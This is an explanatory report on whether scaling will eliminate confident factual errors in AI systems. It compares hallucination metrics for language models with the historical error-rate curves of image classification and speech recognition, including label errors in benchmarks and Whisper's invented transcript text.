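# Will scaling eliminate confident factual errors? Past error-rate curves, impossibility proofs and current measurements

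## What counts as a confident factual error, and how error rates are measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer questions on almost any subject, and some of the answers are false, with nothing in the wording to show it. Researchers usually call these false answers hallucinations. Hallucinations have become much rarer since the first chatbots, but the newest models still produce them. Over the same years, developers have scaled up their models by making them larger and training them on more text with more computation. Researchers disagree about whether further scaling will eliminate hallucinations.

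For example, in November 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude answered "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and added that the fund trades on the New York Stock Exchange. DeepSeek began with "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong. PGGB is an abbreviation for a real organization, the Production Guild of Great Britain. Claude's expansion has no word starting with B, and a privately held fund would not trade on an exchange. ChatGPT did mention that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, but it gave no hint that its expansion might be made up.

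### The error and its neighbours

A confident factual error is a false statement of fact that carries no sign of doubt. A response of "I don't know" is an abstention rather than an error. Hedged answers such as "I would guess 1912" fall in between, and the usual tests handle them crudely. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a factual test from the company Artificial Analysis in which the grader records an abstention only when the response gives no answer. A false hedged guess therefore counts the same as a false flat assertion, so such tests somewhat overstate the number of confident errors.

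Three other kinds of mistake are often called by the same name. The first is a slip in reasoning or counting, such as the claim, cited by Kalai and colleagues, that "SPELL" contains three Ls. The question contains everything needed for the right answer, but the model fails because it handles text in chunks, called tokens, that hide the individual letters. The second is an outdated answer. Every model has a knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training text ends. For the two models in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it is June 2026. If someone new took an office that August, the name either model gives from memory will be wrong, though it was right when the training text ended. The third is a departure from a document that the user supplied, such as a contract summary that includes a clause the contract lacks. Artificial Analysis tests for this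 separately. In its version of a legal benchmark, described on the page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, graders compare each piece of work with the source documents and give no credit for the task if they find a single material invention.

The distinctions matter because different errors need different remedies. Newer training text fixes an outdated answer but not a miscounted letter. The distinctions also matter when reading published figures, since many writers use broader definitions. *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, for instance, counts both false facts and logically inconsistent output as hallucinations. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, gives no pooled error rate, partly because the sources did not share a definition.

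### How a model acquires facts, and what grows when it scales

Developers train a network that contains a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. They have it predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text, and adjust the parameters to make the actual continuation more probable. This pretraining produces a base model, which can continue any text plausibly and has absorbed many facts because facts help with prediction. But the sentences in the training text are not labeled as true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out. The base model has therefore learned only what text tends to look like.

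Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good conversations and on ratings of its responses, so that it follows instructions and, ideally, declines questions it cannot answer.

Scaling means increasing any of four quantities:

- the number of parameters, which gives the model more room to store what it has seen;
- the training data, which expose it to more facts and to more repetitions of each;
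- the computation spent on training, which grows with both of the above;
- the computation spent on reasoning, meaning the working text that many current models write before they answer.

Reasoning can help a model recover a partly stored fact or check one candidate answer against another, but it cannot supply a fact the model never encountered, such as a particular person's birthday.

A model can make fewer factual errors by knowing more or by declining to answer more often when it is unsure. Scaling most directly affects knowledge, while declining depends heavily on post-training, so one can change without the other. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory without search or documents. It gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones, and overall it scored slightly lower,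 though the difference was within the error bars.

### Five measures, two models

Suppose a grader counts how many of a model's responses to N questions are correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or abstentions (a). A partly correct answer is one at the wrong level of detail, such as "25" where the answer key has 24.8. All the usual measures are calculated from these four counts. The table applies them to an invented test of 100 questions. Model A answers every question, 80 correctly and 20 incorrectly. Model B answers 40 correctly and 15 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 45.

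| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / N | 80% | 40% |
| Share wrong | i / N | 20% | 15% |
| Answered-error rate | i / (c + p + i) | 20% | 27% |
| Hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | 100% | 25% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / N | +60 | +25 |

Model A does better on accuracy, answered-error rate and net score, while Model B does better on share wrong and hallucination rate. A user who trusts each answer they read is safer with Model A, because a smaller share of its answers is false. Model B gives fewer false answers in total across the 100 questions. Model A's hallucination rate is 100% because it gave a wrong answer to every question where it lacked the right one.

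The formulas for hallucination rate and net score come from Jackson and colleagues. Their hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right, not of all questions. When they ran the test in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered 0.81 × 0.61, or about 49%, of all questions wrongly. Jackson and colleagues place Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, among the more reliable ones because its hallucination rate was 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%, so it gave about 22 wrong answers for every 16 correct ones.

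Rankings of real models shift in the same way. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Behold Mythos!* that Claude Fable 5 came first on the accuracy part of this test and 15th on the hallucination part. On the current version, Artificial Analysis again shows models from different companies at the top of the two rankings.

A model's measured error rate depends as much on the instructions in the prompt as on the scoring formula. Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Given only the questions, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and abstained on the rest, while the older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. The researchers then added a note to each question explaining that an abstention would earn nothing. GPT-5-mini now abstained on 1.5% of the questions, its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's, and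 its share of wrong answers rose to 76.7%. The note nearly quadrupled the model's errors, although its stored knowledge was the same. Results vary even without such a change, as OpenAI had earlier published 22% correct and 26% wrong for GPT-5-mini on the same questions.

An error rate also depends on the questions asked. Jackson and colleagues deliberately kept questions that frontier models found hard, so getting 49% of them wrong does not show how often a chatbot misleads people who ask ordinary questions. The test has also changed. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company cut it from 6,000 questions to 3,000 for the current version and removed those that had become saturated, meaning too easy to show differences between the best models. Most models score lower as a result, though they have not become worse.

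### Halving times and floors

Progress from 50% wrong to 25% wrong looks far more impressive than progress from 2% to 1%. In relative terms the two are equal, since half of the remaining errors disappear in each case. At 50% a reader meets a false answer every two questions on average, and at 25% every four. At 2% it is every fifty, and at 1% every hundred. Either way the reader can go twice as far before being misled. (In absolute terms they differ a great deal: over a thousand questions the first improvement removes 250 errors and the second removes 10.)

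A useful way to describe a falling error rate is by its halving time, the time it takes to fall by half. Six halvings take an error rate from 50% to below 1%. If the halving time stays constant, the rate keeps shrinking but never reaches zero.

An error floor is a level above zero that the error rate approaches but does not fall below. If the floor is 1% and only the part of the rate above it halves at each step, two halvings reduce a 50% rate to 13.3%, compared with 12.5% without a floor. Few benchmarks could detect that difference. After six halvings the rates are 1.8% and 0.8%. From then on, the first levels off near 1% while the second keeps falling toward zero, so a floor can determine the long-run error rate even if it goes undetected for most of a technology's history.

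### Three meanings of "eliminate"

People who predict whether hallucinations will go away often mean different things by it. Taken literally, eliminating them means that no errors remain. OpenAI holds that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find, but also that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. These claims are compatible, but a program that replies "I don't know" to everything would also meet the literal goal, and nobody would use it, so a claim of zero errors means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

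A second meaning is making fewer errors than a competent person. This standard depends on what the person may consult and how long they have. The AA-Omniscience questions are meant to test facts that only an expert in the field would know, so most people working from memory would score poorly on accuracy, though hopefully they would say when they didn't know an answer. A person with a library and an afternoon would be much harder to beat, and it would then be fairer to compare them with a model that has web search.

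The remaining meaning of "eliminate" is to make errors rare enough for a given use. An invented acronym does little harm, as Kalai and colleagues observe, but an invented load limit for an elevator could do a great deal. They express this difference as a penalty for wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is q − L(1 − q), which is above zero only if q exceeds L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 1, as in the net score, the model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of 9, only when it is more than 90% likely.

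On the invented test, Model A's total is 80 − 20L and Model B's is 40 − 15L. Once the penalty L passes 4, both totals are negative and a user would be better off with no answers. In February 2026 the same researchers ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA at penalties of 3 and 9, and all four scored below zero, even though the prompt stated the scoring terms. Those models were already useful for plenty of work where a wrong answer does less harm, so whether a given model's errors are "few enough" depends on what it is used for.

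### What older technologies can and cannot tell

Usable error records for language models cover only a few years, while those for image recognition, speech recognition, machine translation and face recognition are much longer. Those systems also learn from examples and also improved with larger networks, more data and more computation. Their records are long enough to show whether errors kept halving at a steady pace and whether error rates reached a floor, so they are the obvious basis for a forecast.

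Past error-rate curves might still mislead, because tasks differ in where the answer comes from. OpenAI illustrates this with pet photographs. Given millions of pictures labelled "cat" or "dog", a program can learn to tell the animals apart reliably, because the pictures contain the information it needs. If the labels were the pets' birthdays, the program would keep making errors however advanced it became, because a photograph doesn't show what day a pet was born. Speech recognition resembles the first task, since the words are in the sound, while a closed-book question about an obscure person resembles the second.

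Most of the older tests also required an answer every time. An image classifier on a standard benchmark must choose a label for each picture, so a single error rate describes it, whereas a language model can give fewer wrong answers by abstaining more often. Face recognition is more like the language model case, since a system may report that it has found no match.

The birthday comparison holds strictly only for facts that appear nowhere in the training text. A larger model might store a birthday that appears once, on an obscure page, where a smaller one would not. How well the older curves apply to language models depends partly on how many of the facts people ask about follow a pattern, how many appear in print but rarely, and how many nobody has recorded.

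## Image classification: error rates from 1998 to 2026

Most of the long-term data on image classifiers' error rates comes from two tests. MNIST, released in 1998, has 60,000 images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. ImageNet is a collection of millions of photographs. Starting in 2010, an annual competition used about 1.2 million of them, sorted into 1,000 categories such as "school bus", "cucumber" and many breeds of dog. In both tests, a system picks a category for each picture, and a program checks the choice against an answer key that people wrote.

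ImageNet has two standard error rates. Top-1 error is the share of pictures for which the system's first guess differs from the label. Top-5 error is the share for which none of its first five guesses matches the label. Histories of the competition usually quote top-5 error, while current papers mostly report top-1, and the two give very different impressions of how much error is left.

### The record

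For MNIST, Keysers (2007), in *Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition*, collected the early results. The later ones come from *APAC* (2015) and from An, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition*. The top-5 rates are those of competition winners, as listed in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The top-1 rates follow from accuracies that Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) give in *Are we done with ImageNet?* and, for 2022, that Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) give in *When does dough become a bagel?*

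| Test and measure | Year | System | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1998 | Boosted LeNet-4 | 0.7% |
| | 2006 | Four systems combined (calculated) | 0.35% |
| | 2013 | DropConnect, five networks voting | 0.21% |
| | 2020 | Nine networks voting, drawn at random | 0.19% |
| | 2020 | Nine networks voting, best case | 0.09% |
| ImageNet top-5 | 2010 | Winner, before deep learning | 28.2% |
| | 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
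| | 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| | 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| | 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |
| ImageNet top-1 | 2012 | AlexNet | 43.6% |
| | 2015 | ResNet-152 | 21.8% |
| | 2019 | Noisy Student | 11.6% |
| | 2022 | CoCa | 9.0% |

Between 1998 and 2013, the error rate on MNIST had a halving time of almost nine years. Keysers cites a rule of thumb for character recognition that ten times as much training data cuts the error roughly in half. Whether progress slowed down or sped up after 2013 depends on which of the two 2020 figures one uses. In the experiments of An and colleagues, groups of nine networks drawn at random got 0.19% of the digits wrong on average, which implies a halving time of more than forty years. The 0.09% figure comes from a combination they assembled from the groups that had scored best on the test images themselves, and it implies a halving time of under six years. The two figures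 differ by ten digits out of 10,000. Keysers had warned about this kind of selection years earlier. MNIST has no separate set of images for tuning, so researchers can keep trying variants on the test images until one scores well.

ImageNet errors fell much faster at first. Top-5 error halved about every 16 months from 2012 to 2015. Over the next two years it fell at a rate of one halving every three years, and then the organizers retired the classification contest. Top-1 error took three years to halve between AlexNet and ResNet, more than twice as long as top-5 error. Its halving time then rose to about four and a half years from 2015 to 2019 and about eight years from 2019 to 2022. CoCa was still at the top of CodeSOTA's *ImageNet-1k* (2026), a leaderboard updated in May 2026, though such leaderboards can miss results.

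Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according to Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. But many new papers aren't trying to beat the record. *LiAuto-MindViT* (2026) presents models with accuracies of 81% to 84%, well below CoCa's 91%, and promotes them for needing fewer parameters than rivals with similar scores. *Beyond MACs* (2026) compares the speed of models with about equal accuracy.

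### What the remaining errors were

Some handwritten digits are impossible to read with certainty from the image alone. Keysers printed the images that four of the best systems of the time had misread, and he judged some of the 3s indistinguishable from 5s and some of the 4s from 9s. If a digit looks like a 4 but is labeled 9, one might prefer the system that reads it as a 4. A result in *APAC* fits this explanation. Its best network misread 23 of the 10,000 digits, but its second choice was right for 22 of them. A second network of a different design also failed on only one digit when allowed two guesses, and it was the same digit.

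Other errors were in ImageNet's labels. To build the dataset, researchers searched the web for pictures of each category and asked paid workers whether the category was present. Beyer and colleagues explain that a worker asked whether a picture shows a passenger car may well say yes even if it shows a school bus, which has its own category.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they first had a model assign probabilities to the possible labels of each example. They flagged examples where these probabilities favored a label other than the given one, allowing for how often people confuse the two categories. Five workers then judged each flagged example, or a sample of the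 flagged examples for the two largest sets. The researchers counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

Label errors averaged at least 3.3% across the ten sets. MNIST had the fewest, 15 (0.15%), and QuickDraw, a huge set of doodles, had the most, at about 10%. On ImageNet, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors in the 50,000 validation images, or 5.8%. This is an undercount, because nobody had checked the images that the model didn't flag. Experts then examined a sample of those, spending about a minute on each, and found problems with 16%. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that ImageNet's true error rate was closer to 20%.

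The best combination of 2020 made nine errors on MNIST by the official key. That key contains 15 labels that most reviewers would not endorse, so the combination must have matched the key on at least six of them.

Agreeing with a faulty key is something systems can learn, because the training labels come from the same process and contain the same kinds of mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet models on just the images for which reviewers had settled on a different label. By the original labels, the large NASNet model came first and the small ResNet-18 last. By the corrected labels ResNet-18 came first and NASNet 29th. (Over the whole test set, correcting the labels left the ranking largely unchanged.)

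Beyer and colleagues collected candidate labels from a varied set of models. For the roughly 25,000 validation images where the models and the original ImageNet labels did not all agree, they asked five people which of the candidates were present. An answer counted as correct if it matched any label the raters had accepted. By this standard, the best single model, Noisy Student, was 90.6% accurate, slightly above the 90.0% accuracy of the original labels.

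Their example of desktop computers shows where some of the earlier progress came from. Most photographs in that category also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are also ImageNet categories. A system that recognized every object and named one at random would match the old label about 30% of the time. Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time, so it had learned which of several correct answers the old label was likely to be. Among the weaker half of the models they tested, each extra point of accuracy on the old labels went with an extra 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with 0.51 among the stronger half.

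Vasudevan and colleagues examined the errors of ViT-3B, a top model with three billion parameters and a top-1 accuracy of 89.5%. They used 20,000 ImageNet pictures for which earlier researchers had listed more than one acceptable label where appropriate. The model made 676 mistakes even when any of the listed labels counted as correct, and a panel of five reviewed them all. In one case, the model had labeled a yellow car "taxi", though only its color suggested that it was one. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up the taxis there and found that the model was right.

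The panel decided that in 298 of the 676 cases (44%) the model was right, the picture was unclear or the answer key was wrong. That left 378 mistakes, on about 2% of the pictures. The model mostly confused similar categories, such as two breeds of large white dog. But the panel rated about 40% of the mistakes as major, meaning that a person who knew the categories would find the answer obviously wrong, as when the model labelled a lump of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

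But the 2% is probably too low, because the panel looked only at pictures where the model disagreed with the key and could not catch errors that the model and the key shared. Volkov and colleagues relabeled all 50,000 validation pictures from scratch in 2026 and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the pictures showed more than one category, and 3.8% showed none of the 1,000. EVA-02, the strongest image model they tested, gets 8.6% of the remaining pictures wrong by their labels. About two-thirds of those errors are on the 4,150 pictures that show a valid category but were originally mislabeled. Its error rate on the rest is about 3%.

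OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 is correct 78% of the time overall, compared with 91% for the specialist EVA-02. But on pictures that show a single category and whose old label was wrong, GPT-5.4 is right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%, as one would expect if EVA-02 had learned errors from the old labels. The new labels aren't perfect either. On a set of difficult pictures where the annotators disagreed with GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, they ended up adopting its answer about half the time.

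### The same systems on new pictures

A falling error rate on one set of pictures might mean only that researchers had tuned their systems to those pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a second test set of 10,000 new photographs. They took the photographs from the same website as the originals, chose ones uploaded at around the same time, and gave workers nearly the same instructions. They then ran dozens of existing models on the new set, from AlexNet to the best of 2018.

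Every model did worse on the new pictures, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. Tuning to the old pictures doesn't seem to be the reason. It should have hurt the newest models most, since their designers had the most earlier results to learn from, but those models lost slightly less than the old ones. The models' ranking also hardly changed.

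A better explanation is that the new pictures were a little harder. Recht and colleagues assembled three versions of their test from the same pool of photographs, all with correct labels. The versions differed in how readily workers had recognized the category in the pictures. Average accuracy was 12 points lower than on the original test for one version, 3 points lower for another and 2 points higher for the third. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) later traced most of the drop to noise in the workers' ratings, which meant that the old and new pictures were less closely matched than they appeared. Correcting for this noise left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

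Even so, the experiment limits what a single error curve can show. On the original pictures, top-1 error fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 17.1% for the best model of 2018, a halving time of about four and a half years. On the new pictures, error for the same two systems fell from 56.0% to 27.8%, a halving time of about six years. A curve like ImageNet's is good evidence that systems improved and of which ones were better. But the level where it flattens depends on the pictures as well as the systems, so it would be a mistake to treat that level as an error floor for machine vision.

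### The human standard

People often compare these error rates with a human rate of about 5%, which comes from one trained annotator. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), written by the competition's organizers, reports that the annotator had a top-5 error of 5.1% on 1,500 of the test images, while GoogLeNet had 6.8% on the same images. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reports that the system it introduced was the first to beat the human figure, in early 2015.

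This "human level" is based on one person. A second annotator had an error of 12.0%. GoogLeNet did worse than the first annotator but made about half as many errors as the second, with an error of 5.8% on the second annotator's images. The organizers also estimated that an "optimistic" human annotator would have an error of 2.4% on 204 images, about the same as the winning system of 2017.

The test also measures some things that have little to do with seeing. The better annotator had studied the validation images and used an interface that displayed 13 example pictures for each category. Many of the remaining human errors came from not knowing that a category existed or from confusing very similar categories. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* states that its result does not mean machines are generally better than people at seeing objects. In the later comparison by Vasudevan and colleagues,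 on 1,000 pictures with corrected labels, the best system scored 98.6% and the best human 97.4%. The human scored only 95.4% on animals and other organisms but was slightly ahead of the system on objects, with 99.0% against 98.8%.

The 5% figure for human error is nonetheless still used. A sample evaluation card in *Eval Factsheets* (2025) gives human performance, 94.9% top-5 accuracy, as the ceiling for ImageNet, a decade after systems surpassed it.

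### Why the curves flattened

Below an error rate of about 0.2% on MNIST, a lower rate is no longer clear evidence that a system recognizes digits better. A system at that level makes about 20 errors, but the test set has 15 doubtful labels, and some of its digits are ambiguous however they are labeled.

ImageNet is harder to judge, but its curve also flattened mainly because of flawed labels. Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed a second model, Greedy Soups, in the same way as ViT-3B. Its top-1 error was about an eighth lower than ViT-3B's (9.1% against 10.5%), but the number of mistakes the panel confirmed was about a third lower (249 against 378). So the systems were still improving at a good pace while the published curve flattened. Waning interest probably explains part of the rest. The contest had ended in 2017, and researchers who could gain only a fraction of a point, some of it by matching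 bad labels, had reason to work on speed instead.

The systems may still have had a limit of their own. Both models made major mistakes, and EVA-02's 3% error rate on pictures where the old and new labels agree is not negligible. But the two most careful attempts to correct the answer key leave top systems with error rates as far apart as 1.4% (Greedy Soups, by the panel's review) and 8.6% (EVA-02, by the 2026 labels), so these data can neither confirm nor rule out a limit such as a 1% error floor.

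### Systems that always had to answer

Both tests required an answer for every picture, including the 3.8% of ImageNet's validation pictures that show none of the categories. In about 14% of the 378 mistakes, the picture showed something outside the list of categories that resembled something on it. For example, the model answered "hamster" for a picture of a chinchilla, which has no category. A system that could answer "none of these" might have avoided these mistakes without being any better at recognizing objects.

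The fall in top-5 error from 28.2% to 2.25% is evidence of how quickly larger networks and more data can improve recognition. No system could abstain, so the results do not measure how quickly a system can learn to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong.

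## Speech recognition and machine translation: falling averages and invented output

Speech recognizers and translation programs sometimes write whole sentences that match nothing in the recording or the original document. An image classifier can't do this because it can only pick a wrong label from a fixed list. Average error rates in speech recognition have fallen a long way since the 1990s, but a low average is a poor measure of how often a system invents a sentence.

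### Word error rate

Researchers score a speech recognizer by its word error rate. They line up its transcript with a reference transcript that a person has written, and count the words it replaced (substitutions), left out (deletions) and added (insertions):

Word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, give an example from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer. A speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper's transcript began "Take the bread and add butter". That is two substitutions in six words, a word error rate of 33%. Whisper then added a sentence nobody had said, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." Its nine words count as insertions and bring the rate to 11/6, or 183%. A word error rate can exceed 100% because a system can insert any number of words.

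### The Switchboard record

The best-known test of conversational speech is Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. Researchers often pair it with CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives, who speak more casually. The figures for the 1990s come from ISIP, a speech research institute. The later figures come from *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016), *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) and *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022).

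| Year | System or people | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Best system | 43% | – |
| 1997 | Best systems (newer Switchboard calls) | 35.1% | 53.7% |
| Early 2010s (approximate) | Leading systems | 14% | – |
| 2016 | Microsoft system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft's hired transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| 2017 | IBM system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| 2017 | IBM's best hired transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
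| 2022 | IBM record, usual scoring | 4.3% | – |
| 2022 | Same IBM transcripts, corrected scoring | 2.3% | – |

On the usual scoring, the Switchboard error rate fell tenfold in 27 years, halving about every eight years. The pace was very uneven. From 1997 to the early 2010s the halving time was roughly eleven years, an imprecise figure because the test calls changed in between. Progress in the 2000s also looks slow partly because of a gap in the record. NIST, the US standards agency, tested systems on telephone speech from 2002 to 2004 and then switched to recordings of meetings, according to its *Rich Transcription Evaluation*. After neural networks took over, the rate more than halved within a few years.

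In Microsoft's experiments, training one network on 2,000 hours of calls instead of 300 cut the Switchboard error rate from 10.0% to 8.6%. Adding neural language models, which estimate how likely each word is given the words around it, cut it to 6.6%. These models helped the system choose between words that sound alike, but they contained information only about what people tend to say, not about what the caller had said.

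### The dispute over human parity

Microsoft announced in 2016 that its speech recognition system had reached human parity. Researchers had long quoted a human error rate of 4%, but Xiong and colleagues traced that figure to a "personal communication" and could find no data behind it. They measured the human rate themselves by adding the test calls, without comment, to one week's batch of the recordings Microsoft regularly sent to a commercial transcription firm. The transcribers' error rates on the two sets of test calls, 5.9% and 11.3%, were slightly above the system's.

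Saon and colleagues at IBM thought those numbers looked high. They hired three transcribers who knew about the project's rules and listened to each recording three or four times, and a fourth who checked the results. The best of the three made errors on 5.1% of Switchboard words and only 6.8% of CallHome words. IBM's own system did a little worse on Switchboard and much worse on CallHome. The researchers also pointed out that the systems had been trained on the voices of 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers.

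Both companies measured something real. Microsoft's system matched professionals doing ordinary paid work, and neither system matched a careful person listening to relatives chat.

Five years later, Faria and colleagues had a linguist correct the reference transcripts. They also fixed oddities in the scoring, such as always counting "I'm" as two words. With these corrections, IBM's record error rate fell from 4.3% to 2.3%. Nearly half of the published error had come from the reference and the scoring, much as label errors had inflated the ImageNet rates. The two best human transcription services tested scored 4.3% and 4.8% by the corrected method, so IBM's research system clearly made fewer errors than they did on Switchboard.

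Word error rate counts a missing word and a made-up word equally, but people and machines differ in how often they make each error. Faria and colleagues also bought a cheap "first draft" transcript from a human service. Its word error rate was 13%, twice that of Google's recognizer, mostly because the transcribers had left words out. (Some of the gap may come from how the scoring handled overlapping speech.) But 2.7% of the words they wrote were wrong, compared with 4.7% of Google's. Xiong and colleagues had also found that people delete more and substitute less than machines. They suggest that transcribers may be in a hurry or may avoid writing down what they are unsure of. If the transcribers left out words because they were unsure, they were abstaining, and word error rate penalized them for it.

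### Current rates, and harder recordings

Developers now compare systems mainly by averages over several collections of recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranks 86 systems as of March 2026. Its collections include meetings, parliamentary speeches, business calls and LibriSpeech, a standard test made from audiobooks, with a clean part and a noisier part. Read speech is comparatively easy, and in 2016 Xiong and colleagues already described machines as matching people on carefully read newspaper text.

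The best average error rate for short English clips is 5.4%, and the tenth-best is 6.1%. For long recordings, which include interviews and whole earnings calls, the best is 7.3%. Whisper's large-v3 model scores 7.4% on the short clips and 11.2% on the long ones. These recordings differ from those used in 2017, so an average above 5% doesn't show a lack of progress since then.

Error rates on individual recordings can be far higher than these averages. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ran seven leading recognizers on English earnings calls by speakers from 27 countries and kept 3,611 of the clips on which the systems disagreed most. On these clips, large-v3 had a word error rate of 31%, and one of its competitors had 110%. The reference transcripts were often wrong too, and the final reviewer could not make out the speech in 14% of the examples.

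### Sentences nobody spoke

OpenAI promoted Whisper as having near "human level robustness and accuracy", according to Fortune (2024). Engineers and researchers who used it kept finding sentences in its transcripts that no one had said. Speech researchers call these hallucinations, meaning output that departs from the material the user supplied.

Koenecke and colleagues made the first large outside count of text invented by Whisper. They took 13,140 clips, averaging about ten seconds, from interviews with 437 people. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and the others had no speech impairment. They ran the clips through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023. They had noticed that invented text usually changes between runs while the real words stay the same, so they looked for clips whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the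 speaker had said, then checked these by hand.

The researchers found invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because their method misses any invention that came out identically both times. They judged 38% of the invented passages harmful. In one, a speaker describes a boy taking an umbrella, and the transcript adds a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people. Other passages added names, family relationships or illnesses. Some ended with "Thank you for watching!", which the researchers connect to reports that OpenAI used Whisper on more than a million hours of YouTube videos.

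Invented text appeared in the transcripts of 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from other speakers. People with aphasia pause more, and longer stretches without speech were associated with a higher risk of invented text.

In December 2023, after an update to Whisper, the researchers reran the 187 clips and found invented text in only 12. Some drop was to be expected because they had chosen clips on which Whisper had failed, and its failures are partly random. But about two-thirds of the clips had failed in both spring runs, so chance can't explain most of the improvement. The researchers found no comparable inventions when they ran the same clips through recognizers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. That comparison was biased against Whisper because it used only clips on which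 Whisper had failed.

### How a low average hides them

The clips in that study averaged about 14 words. If each invention added ten words, inventions in 1.4% of clips would raise the word error rate by about one percentage point. Several systems on the current leaderboard are within a point of each other, so a system that invented a sentence in one of every seventy clips could still rank first if it made slightly fewer ordinary transcription errors than its rivals.

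The other errors in the average are usually much easier to tolerate. As Koenecke and colleagues observe, a reader who sees "orchestra violence" can guess that the speaker said "orchestra violins". An invented but fluent sentence about a patient's medication gives the reader no clue that anything is wrong.

Barański and colleagues tested how well automatic methods detect invented text in transcripts. Ten paid annotators had marked every word or phrase that had no counterpart in the audio. Even some transcripts with a word error rate as low as 6% contained inventions. The best detector, which used signals from inside Whisper's network, identified 59% of the transcripts with inventions, but nearly half of the transcripts it flagged contained none. Two general-purpose language models did worse, even though the researchers gave them the correct transcript for comparison.

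### Measurements on newer systems

In their study, all seven recognizers invented text, including three from Nvidia, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI. The systems invented text in 21% to 44% of the clips, but the clips were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't measure performance in ordinary use. Whisper large-v3 invented text in 24% of the clips and its predecessor, large-v2, in 44%. Most inventions were short. For the average system, ten stock phrases such as "thank you" and "okay" accounted for 55% of inventions. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) proposes using a list of such phrases to find and remove inventions, but this could also remove real speech, since people on business calls do say "thank you". When Barański and colleagues had a language model rate the severity of the inventions, it classed more than a quarter of each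 system's as changing or contradicting the meaning.

Speech recognition systems now very rarely invent text on ordinary test recordings. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports rates of 0.007% to 0.014% on English speech for eight recent systems, or at most one clip in 7,000. The rates are between 0.3% and 1.8% where speakers switch between languages. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) reports 0.002% on Mandarin for a system whose training included added noise. Inventions are more common in noisy conversation. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) describes two systems that seldom hallucinated on European Parliament speeches but did so in up to 20% of cases on CallHome. The studies define an invention differently, so small differences between their rates mean little.

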